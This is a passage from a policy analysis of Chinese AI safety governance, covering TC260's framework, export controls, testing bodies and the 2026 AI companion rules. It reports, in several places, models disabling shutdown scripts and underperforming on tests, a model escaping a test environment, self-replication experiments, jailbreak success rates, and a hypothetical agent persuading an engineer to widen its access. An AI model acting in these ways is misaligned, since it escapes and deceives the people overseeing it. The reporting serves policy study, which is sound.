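The drafters may have been writing partly for foreign readers. TC260 publishes an official English translation with each version, and the framework refers to international cooperation throughout. If diplomacy were the main purpose, the passages on loss of control would be weak evidence of what Chinese regulators intend to do at home. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for version 2.0 and concluded that it was mainly for domestic readers. The CAC released it at its annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 also came out at the cybersecurity week.

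### How WG9 can turn the list into standards

Wen called the framework a yardstick that regulators may use even though it is not mandatory. It can become more than a yardstick if TC260 turns its categories into standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. For each standard, TC260 invites organisations to help write it and publishes the draft for comment.

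TC260 has a new permanent working group on AI safety, WG9, to do this work. The framework already gives the group a list of risks and an official vocabulary, but its members still have to decide what a company must measure, how to measure it, and what result is good enough.

Risk grading shows how the process works. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme that grades systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for, and how widely people use them. The drafters asked sector regulators to adapt the scheme to their own fields. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal risk-grading standard. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors.

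These factors work well for a diagnostic tool that hospitals use across the country, but less well for a very capable model that a company has trained and not yet released. Such a model has no users and perhaps no fixed purpose, so only its intelligence would point to a high risk. Unless WG9 gives intelligence enough weight to decide the grade alone, the standard could fail to grade these models as high-risk while only their developers know what they can do.

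The plan of January 2025 also included standards on loss of control, but the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer reported nine months later were on labels for AI-generated content. Labels serve the CAC's oldest mission, and inspectors can easily check for them, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a model will resist human control. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of AI evaluation as immature everywhere and China's system for testing frontier risks as behind that of the United States. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told state television that there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or weak safety guardrails. WG9 could therefore struggle to write a standard on loss of control even with the full support of every ministry.

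### Why frontier risk grew in this document

The framework was probably able to cover frontier risk because an advisory text does not need the consent of other ministries. In 2024 the same committee, under the same regulator, removed a sentence on weapons and self-replication from the test standard, which companies have to follow. It then discussed both weapons and loss of control in the voluntary framework.

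The two documents differ in more than consent. A TC260 standard, like the framework, does not carry the signatures of MIIT or the NDRC, but it imposes costs on companies, and assessors have to be able to apply it. The framework imposes no such costs, so neither ministries nor companies have much reason to oppose a paragraph in it. But the lack of costs cannot explain why the paragraphs changed, because the framework was just as advisory in 2024 as in 2026, when it discussed models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

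Another explanation is that the CAC is extending its remit. Geopolitechs argues that the agency has avoided new binding laws since the rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Version 3.0 fits this argument, because an internet regulator's committee now describes the dangers of factory robots, surgical machines and driverless vehicles, which other ministries supervise. If those ministries adopt the committee's grading scheme, they will be using the CAC's definition of a serious risk.

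However, the framework gives the CAC no power to inspect robot factories or regulate the developers of the deceptive models it describes. The CAC may be preparing to claim authority later, or it may simply have active technical staff who read about the same incidents as everyone else. The argument would be much stronger if a binding rule put the CAC in charge of testing for loss of control.

The framework's wording is evidence of the top leadership's influence. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 lists the same three in the same order. The preface to version 3.0 also presents the framework as part of a search for answers to four "questions of the times" about AI, a phrase familiar from Xi's speeches.

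The commerce ministry has used some of the same language. In October 2026, its spokesperson explained a draft list of export controls and repeated word for word a clause of principle 1.5 on building a firm safety baseline, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The spokesperson's answer on AI also opened with the same statement as the preface to version 3.0, that AI innovation has entered a period of unprecedented activity. The commerce ministry does not answer to the CAC. Its staff could have copied the framework, but a common source higher up seems more likely, which would fit a new line from the leadership.

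It is less clear that the leadership's line changed. Xi had called for human control of AI in October 2023, before any version of the framework existed, and version 1.0 covered loss of control seven months before the study session. The leadership's language also did not oblige every agency to share the concern, and the state security minister's essay of September 2026 had no heading for loss of control.

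The leaders' statements are also very general, whereas the new material is technical. In his remarks to the Politburo, Xi did not tell the drafters to write about models that deliberately underperform on tests. These details came from research and reported incidents, so learning by the drafters best explains the growth between 2024 and 2026. The leadership's repeated calls for control made it safe to include such details, and because the text is advisory, nobody had to spend money complying with them.

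### Open-weight models and the missing duty

Open-weight models are a good test of whether the framework's concerns become requirements, because a strict rule would affect many of China's leading developers. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, lets anyone download, run and alter it. Users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

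Officials had generally supported the release of open models. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. Its drafters warned that flaws in an open model could spread to every product built on it and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". The only countermeasure they proposed was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

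In version 3.0, TC260 identifies the central problem with open models, which is that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. TC260 thus treats open models as having different weaknesses from closed ones, and does not suggest that the most capable models should stay closed.

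Version 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, according to the television interview with Wen reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer called these prohibitions red lines, but the document is voluntary, and rules on downloading and use burden users more than the developer that decides whether to publish a model.

The Interim Measures and the ethics review measures are binding, but neither requires a company to test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks before publishing its weights, so developers decide whether to run such tests.

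### What the draft export catalogue is for

A binding instrument for the largest models appeared in October 2026, but it concerns exports. On October 16, the commerce ministry and MOST published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026) and took comments until November 15. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of the Chinese owner.

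The draft contains the kind of threshold that the ethics review measures lack. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft's criteria for large-model technology include training with 10²⁶ computing operations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency. The draft does not specify which assessments count.

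Some entries concern dangerous AI capabilities. Xinhua reports that the ministries want to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. Other entries would protect the state's secrets. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover models trained on key sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work.

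The treatment of open models best reveals the draft's priorities. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models already released would be exempt and that future open releases could receive automatic licences. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said such exports could in practice go ahead as soon as the company reported them.

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, and a firm in Singapore wants to use it. If the company installs a copy on the firm's servers, the draft treats this as an export of restricted technology, which needs a licence. If the company keeps the model in China and sells access over the internet, the controls do not apply. If it publishes the weights, it qualifies for an automatic licence, and anyone, including the Singapore firm, can download the model. The draft therefore makes publication much easier than a private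 transfer to one known customer, whereas a control designed to stop the spread of dangerous abilities would examine publication most closely, because it reaches the most people and nobody can reverse it.

This makes more sense if the main aim is to keep valuable technology and research in China. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping intellectual property and research at home while selling access abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise describes the proposals as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. The commerce ministry also cites preventing misuse, which is a credible reason for the malware entries but not for a size threshold that a company can satisfy by giving the model away. Even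 the ban on malware technology would restrict only its export, not its development in China.

Part of the negotiation took place before the public saw the text. Reuters reported in July that authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not restrict access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry says that it and MOST worked with the authorities responsible for each industry, commissioned assessments from research institutes and trade bodies, and listened to major companies. The exemptions suit those companies and the ministries that promote them, although the ministries may have intended from the start to leave such access unrestricted. MOST has revised the catalogue with the commerce ministry since 2001, so its signature is not a sign of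 renewed influence over AI.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a stricter policy on open releases than any Chinese agency had imposed. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will assess its models for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, then assign each candidate release to one of three levels in each area.

| Level | Risk compared with other models | Condition for releasing the weights |
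|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in a reference set | Release allowed |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference set | Mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | No release unless analysis shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, the same minimum as in MOST's 2023 measures, so that binding rule may have influenced how DeepSeek makes the decision, though not what it tests for. According to 程, the members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, whereas MOST's measures also call for an outside member.

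DeepSeek's policy ties L1 to what other companies have already released, so each time one of them releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek may publish riskier models without extra conditions. A regulator could correct this weakness by setting a fixed limit, but no Chinese agency has done so, and DeepSeek can change its own policy at any time.

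## The contest over a national AI safety institute, model testing and emergency response

DeepSeek's policy relies on the company to test its own models. Britain and the United States also have government institutes, announced at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, that test the strongest models for dangerous abilities. China had several bodies that tested AI but no national institute. In 2024 its agencies debated whether to create one and who should own it.

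### The contest of 2024

This contest left no drafts to compare. The main account is a footnote by Sheehan, based partly on unnamed sources. He writes that the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes for November 2024, and China did not want to be excluded. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it needed its own institute to be considered for an invitation, and some leading Chinese experts began pushing the government to found one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through late summer and autumn, and Sheehan was told that parts of it, which he does not identify, competed to own the institute.

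Public events fit this account. According to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin called for a Chinese institute at a conference in July 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes what looked like several rival bids. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's institute. But when the international network of AI safety institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among its ten members.

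These events show rivalry between research groups, and only Sheehan's sources link that rivalry to a contest within the bureaucracy. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) treats bureaucratic friction as one of several possible reasons for China's absence. Alternatively, the organisers may have wanted to keep China out, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

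The outcome was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its members launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two MIIT institutes, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The founding members do not include the new safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai or any body under the CAC, although the CAC runs the mandatory testing of public chatbots.

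Sheehan writes that the association is not formally part of the government, but that he and others were told it is under the NDRC. The public record is vaguer. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said only that the association had government support, and Singer and colleagues named the NDRC as a possible backer. Placing the association under the NDRC would fit its coordinating role, and would have settled any dispute between the CAC and MIIT by giving the association to neither. The membership is less neutral, because MIIT has two institutes in the association and the CAC has none.

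The bargaining model would predict a coalition of existing bodies if no agency could impose its own candidate, since every member keeps its staff, budget and tests. Singer and colleagues note that the government also avoided having to "pick winners". Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* suggests that the structure may be loose because the research institutions lacked unified leadership and the government had not settled on an approach. However, Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing organisations. Chinese officials may simply have chosen the easiest way to join international discussions of AI safety.

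### What the association can do

In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in talks with such institutes, and it can also advise the government. Its website was only in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in English.

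In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A foreign government body produced some of the best evidence on how hard a Chinese model is to contain. CnAISDA would have had to ask one of its members to run a similar test.

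At home, the association has mainly brought companies together. In July 2025 it convened a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that updated the safety pledge of December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new text calls for more assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" and that five companies signed for the first time. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The association has no power to enforce the pledge.

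CnAISDA's role abroad may also shrink. In July 2026, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Geopolitechs had predicted that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety. If so, CnAISDA would lose its main task, and it has not gained a comparable one at home.

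### Who tests models

Testing remains divided among bodies with different owners and powers.

| Tester | Owner | What it tests | Companies' obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, using TC260's standard | CAC | Mainly forbidden content and discrimination | Mandatory for public services that can influence opinion |
| CAICT | MIIT | Hallucinations, misuse of coding models, platforms and devices; frontier risks added in 2026 | Voluntary |
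| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | MIIT | Planned benchmark for content, privacy, fairness and reliability | None announced |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Cyberattack, biological risks, self-replication and other frontier risks | None; the laboratory tests as research |
| MSS | MSS | Cyber vulnerabilities | Not public |

Shanghai AI Laboratory's work comes closest to that of the British institute. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, in areas including biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has also run experiments on these dangers. In one, described by AI Safety in China, researchers put 21 models in situations where they might copy themselves without being told to, such as a sudden rise in workload or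 a cut in computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

In another experiment, the laboratory and its partners had seven models attack simulated computer networks. Some models exploited a single simple flaw, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is out of date because the models that the state security minister named in his essay were released later. The laboratory can publish such findings, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

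The MSS, which helps test for software vulnerabilities, may want a larger role. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the ministry's head called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

MIIT began work on a second benchmark in July 2026. Its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build it, arguing that current frameworks could not meet complex governance needs. The South China Morning Post's report, Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's standard. MIIT's centre seems to be basing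 its own test on the CAC's list of risks, which would give MIIT more testing work without extending the tests to frontier risks.

### What CAICT measured

CAICT has the longest record of regular testing. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included items on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination tests had a rate above 10 percent. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, took the update's narrow focus as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. He corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write code.

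CAICT ran the coding tests in July 2025 on fifteen open models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China gives the main results:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.
- 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
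- Models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks, which use elaborate wording to get around a model's safeguards.
- Models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7 percent of the time.

These tests measured a frontier risk directly, and the results were bad. The results had no automatic consequences for the developers, because CAICT is not a regulator and the CAC's filing test has no pass mark for attack code. CAICT also anonymised most of its results, probably because it depends on companies to volunteer and has to protect them from embarrassment. As a result, outsiders often cannot tell which models did badly.

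The first evaluation round of 2026 was voluntary too. CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The five categories covered models themselves, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, AI used for security work, and infrastructure. One test measures how autonomously AI can write code. AI Safety in China reports that the second version of CAICT's benchmark, from 2026, added frontier risks.

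That addition is a change of emphasis from a November 2025 report in which CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low priority" because it considered the potential harm unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology, though very severe. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, as a medium priority, because they already happen often.

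CAICT called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, and an institute with limited staff has to set priorities. But its method ranks a new danger low until the technology for it exists, which may leave little time to develop tests. CAICT also left chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the report, although its president had previously stressed their importance. It observed that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

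### AI in emergency planning

AI entered China's national emergency planning in the same month that CnAISDA was launched. On February 25, 2025, the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. Concordia AI found that the plan lists AI safety among the risks that require monitoring, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, a Politburo study session classed AI risks as a public security issue, alongside disaster prevention and food safety.

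Zhang and colleagues note that the plan's list also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The entry does not fully support that conclusion, because AI *anquan* could refer to a data leak or a wave of fake news as easily as to a model that escapes control.

TC260 wrote more detailed instructions for companies that provide generative AI services. It published a draft emergency response guide in December 2024 and the final version on September 22, 2025. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

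1. Content security incidents involve harmful or illegal output. The guide's examples include an AI system that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
2. Data security incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
3. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops working.

Companies grade incidents at four levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Examples include misinformation that threatens national security on a large scale, at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data, at the second-highest. Companies should prepare teams, hold drills and monitor their systems. When an incident occurs, they should contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, report it to regulators if it is significant, and review what went wrong.

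TC260's emergency response guide for companies briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks, but no other dangerous misuse and no loss of control, although TC260 had covered both weapons and loss of control a week earlier in version 2.0 of its governance framework.

Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of its isolated test environment and enters another company's server. The developer might treat this as a cyberattack under the guide. But the guide's scale grades incidents by damage, so an intrusion that did little harm would rank low even though it showed that the developer could not contain its model. The guide is also written for service providers, and this model does not yet provide a service.

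Experts close to the CAC have proposed stronger measures for international use. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report calling for emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. According to AI Safety in China, official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

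Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could fill the domestic gap by requiring each frontier developer to state in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results will trigger action and what it will then do. These steps fit the prevention and monitoring stages already in TC260's guide, so regulators could add them without designing a new emergency system.

### The effect of divided ownership

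The division probably helped expertise develop. Shanghai AI Laboratory could study self-replication, and CAICT could test attack code, without waiting for the CAC to take an interest. If the CAC had won control of a single institute in 2024, political content might well have dominated its work. MIIT may also have been a poor choice to run it, given how CAICT ranked loss of control. The bodies also cooperate to some extent. One of CAICT's 2025 reports has authors from MIIT and the police.

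The drawback is that different institutions hold the expertise and the authority. The CAC can require a test before a public launch, but that test barely covers frontier risks. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory know more about these risks, but neither the Interim Measures nor the ethics review measures oblige a company to give them access to an unreleased model. ChinAI cites an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

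Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that political will produces little practical cooperation without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results. Domestic testing also needs such agencies, but merging the existing testers would not be enough, because the lack of a duty to test for frontier risk matters more than the number of testers. TC260 could add questions on weapons and cyberattacks to the CAC's mandatory test without approval from MIIT or the NDRC, but it has not done so.

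Companies publish few safety test results that could make up for the missing duty. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately.

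## The rules on AI companions, December 2025 to July 2026

The CAC now has binding rules on emotional dependence on AI but none on frontier risk. On December 27, 2025, it published draft measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services" under its name alone and took comments until January 25. These services imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The best-known are AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative. The CAC issued the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, with four co-signers (the NDRC, MIIT, the MPS and the State Administration for Market Regulation). The measures took effect on July 15.

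*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft as the first to apply China's measures against gaming and internet addiction to AI. Participants in Chinese policy debates often cited the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In a Chinese case, state media reported in June 2025 that an app called Zhumengdao had led a ten-year-old girl to harm herself, according to a law article in Sun Yat-sen University's journal (Dong and Wang, 2026).

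TC260 had listed addiction to such products as a risk in version 2.0 of its advisory governance framework, three months before the draft. That risk became the subject of a binding rule within seven months. The framework's entries on weapons and loss of control have not led to a comparable rule.

### What changed between the two texts

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
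| Scope | Services that interact emotionally with people (Article 2) | "Continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work, education and research tools without it are exempt (Article 2) |
| Title of chapter 2 | Regulation of services | Promotion and regulation of services |
| Encouraged uses | Culture and company for older people, once providers have fully shown that the service is safe and reliable (Article 6) | Also childcare and support for special groups; no such condition; support for chips and algorithms (Article 6) |
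| Suicidal users | An employee takes over the conversation (Article 11) | "Necessary measures" to intervene (Article 13) |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats (Article 15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Article 16) |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship (Article 12) | Ban on virtual relatives and partners; guardian's consent for other services under age 14 (Article 14) |
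| Older users | Ban on imitating their relatives or other specific people close to them (Article 13) | Guidance and warnings; no ban (Article 15) |
| Fines where other laws are silent | None (Article 29) | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation harms life or health (Article 30) |

AI Safety in China summarises the final version as softer overall but stricter on child protection. The fines are an exception to the softening. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC dropped fines from its generative AI draft. The list of forbidden content also grew to include stirring up antagonism between groups and "historical nihilism", the official term for challenging the Party's account of history.

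For older minors, the final text is stricter than the draft in some ways and looser in others. The draft required a guardian's consent before anyone under 18 could use an emotional companion. Under the final text, a 16-year-old cannot have a virtual girlfriend but can use a virtual friend that is not an "intimate" character without a parent's consent. The final rule is clearly tighter for younger children, and it adds a ban on content that could lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour or pick up bad habits.

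The narrower scope probably relieved more companies than any other change. Singer and Sheehan point out that the draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most will respond emotionally when prompted. In January, the law firm Han Kun suggested that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. The word "continuous" makes the scope somewhat clearer, but the final text does not specify how long or how personal a conversation has to be for the rules to apply.

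A technical standard may settle that question. While the CAC was revising the draft, TC260 called for submissions for an accompanying standard. Hong Yanqing, the law professor, who also sits on the committee, proposed three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. A conversation that met two of them would count as emotional interaction. If TC260, which is the CAC's own committee, adopts such a test, it will decide how far the rule reaches, and the four co-signers will not have to sign the standard.

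### A user in crisis

If a user told an AI companion that they intended to end their life, the draft required the company to respond at once with prepared messages that offered comfort and a route to professional help. An employee then had to take over the conversation, and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. But only minors and older people had to name such a contact when they registered, so the company might have had nobody to call about a 30-year-old. If the company found that the user was at serious risk, it also had to restrict or stop the service and report to the authorities.

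The final text requires the company to ask every user for their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If the user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. Once the user clearly expresses suicidal intent, the company must intervene with "necessary measures", such as providing assistance, and promptly notify the contact. The text does not require an employee to join the conversation, and it drops the duty to report to the authorities. If the company fails to act and the user comes to harm, regulators can fine it up to 200,000 yuan, a small sum for a large platform.

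The human takeover requirement would have been expensive to meet. ByteDance's assistant Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. If only one in 100,000 wrote such a message in a month, trained staff would have had to take over about 3,450 conversations, or 115 a day.

Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger who suddenly appears in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final text therefore drops a costly safeguard of uncertain value and makes the cheaper one, calling someone the user knows, more likely to work. The protection users get will depend heavily on what companies count as necessary measures, because a message with a hotline number might be enough.

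### Co-signers' missions and companies' costs

The clauses on supervision contain the best evidence of bargaining between agencies. The draft mentioned only "relevant departments" alongside the CAC. Article 4 of the final text, like the 2023 rules on generative AI, lists the supervising departments by field: economic planning, industry, policing, market regulation, and press and publication. The first three are also among the authorities that, with the CAC, can summon a company's executives under Article 29. Provincial CAC offices now have to share companies' safety assessments with other departments. However, the final text names the press regulator even though it did not sign the rules, so the CAC was not only rewarding its co-signers.

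The new language on promotion fits the priorities of the NDRC and MIIT. Dong and Wang note that the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which the NDRC implements, had called for faster development of companion apps. The final text encourages more uses for these apps, and its support for chips, algorithms and software frameworks matches MIIT's industrial mission. The CAC gave up little by accepting these additions. It conceded more by dropping the condition that providers first show their service to be safe, although that condition applied only to new uses that the state encouraged.

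The evidence of police influence is mixed. The final text requires companies to respond to a user's serious financial loss as they would to a suicidal crisis, by intervening and calling the emergency contact, which could help stop fraud. But it also removed measures against telecoms fraud from the list of management systems that every provider needs, and the police probably didn't request that change.

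The market regulator's influence is harder to find. As a consumer protection agency, it has an obvious interest in apps that manipulate people into spending money, but the draft already covered such manipulation and let guardians block payments. The general clause on supervision names the regulator, but the clauses on summoning executives and imposing penalties do not.

MOST and the Ministry of Education signed the 2023 rules but not the companion rules. The education ministry's absence is surprising because the companion rules deal so much with children. The draft cited the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, but the final text does not. In 2023 the CAC had added the same law to a rule that MOST signed, so the choice of legal basis may partly reflect which agencies are involved.

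Companies gained most from the changes to operating duties, which gave no agency new powers. Existing standards let developers train on users' chats unless a user opted out. Singer and Sheehan warned in February that requiring each user's consent would be a major blow, because almost all companies use such data, and called that requirement a prime candidate for softening. They also said the human takeover duty was logistically complicated. Both duties were weaker by April.

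Company submissions are not public, so it is unclear from the timing whether the drafters loosened the rules because of lobbying or because they reconsidered on their own. A change in the leadership's policy is a less likely cause, because the AI Plus plan was already four months old when the CAC published the stricter draft. Companies did not get everything they might have wanted on data. Han Kun advises in its commentary on the final rules that opt-out systems may still have to change, and users presumably share a lot of sensitive information with companions.

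### Why minors gained and older people lost

The ban on virtual partners for minors had strong public and political support, so an agency that opposed it would have had few allies. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces found that over 20 percent tended to depend on AI, and a similar share preferred chatting with AI to talking with people. CGTN (2026) reports that a CAC official cited concern about minors' mental well-being when the agency released the rules.

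The ban also cost the industry fairly little. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) puts the Chinese companion market at about 50 billion yuan in 2025, with people aged 18 to 24 making up around 65 percent of users. Companies can still sell virtual partners to these users. The takeover and consent duties, by contrast, would have applied to customers of every age.

Observers have also linked the rules to China's falling birth rate. Concern about births may explain some of the official interest in relationships with machines, but it does not explain the ban well, because the adults who could have children are still allowed to have virtual partners.

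A vulnerable group with less support and more commercial value can end up with weaker protection, as older people did. Roeingh describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei who fell in love with an AI character, talked to it for ten hours a day and spent a lot of money on the service. The draft would have barred companies from imitating an older user's relatives, which could comfort a widow or help a fraudster, but the final text dropped the ban. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, more than half of them living apart from their children. Both versions encouraged AI companionship for the elderly, and a strict ban would have restricted a market that the government wants to grow.

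Software can perform most of the duties that remained for all users. Providers must tell users they are talking to a machine, remind them about the time every two hours and let them leave without obstruction. Providers also may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent.

Even the softer text had large effects. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on June 30, and on July 15 Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao shut down the customised characters that millions of people had used. All three kept their general assistants, which the narrower scope allowed. Doubao directed users to Maoxiang, a ByteDance companion app. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters, all of them teachers or tutors, but its privacy policy says only that the app "may" require age verification. Children can also get around the ban by registering with an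 adult's identity number.

### Manipulation, dependence and frontier risk

Frontier risk was never really part of this negotiation. Neither version contains a provision on weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape human control. Article 3 of the draft came closest, with a call to prevent "abuse and loss of control". The final text replaced this with a call for services to develop in a positive direction, and added that development and security deserve equal weight. TC260 uses the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), for AI that humans can no longer govern, but in a clause on companion apps it more likely meant a market getting out of hand. The draft clause also created no duty.

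The duties on manipulation and dependence still have some bearing on it. DeepSeek now says it will assess harmful manipulation, among other dangers, before releasing a model's weights. Roeingh notes that Article 8 bans excessive pandering to users as a pattern of behaviour, whatever the content of individual messages. To check for this, a company would have to study how a model influences someone over weeks of conversation, which TC260's test of single answers cannot show. Methods for doing this could also help researchers detect a model that manipulates the people supervising it.

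The legal duties would not apply to such a model in most settings. Suppose a coding agent persuades an engineer to give it wider access to a company's servers. The rule does not cover the agent, because it is a work tool without continuous emotional interaction. Even if it did, Article 8 covers only manipulation that harms the user's own rights, and here the harm would fall on the employer or the public. The draft had listed "algorithmic manipulation" and misleading information as forbidden means, without requiring harm to the user's rights. The final text gives only emotional manipulation as an example, which makes the clause even less applicable to this kind of case.

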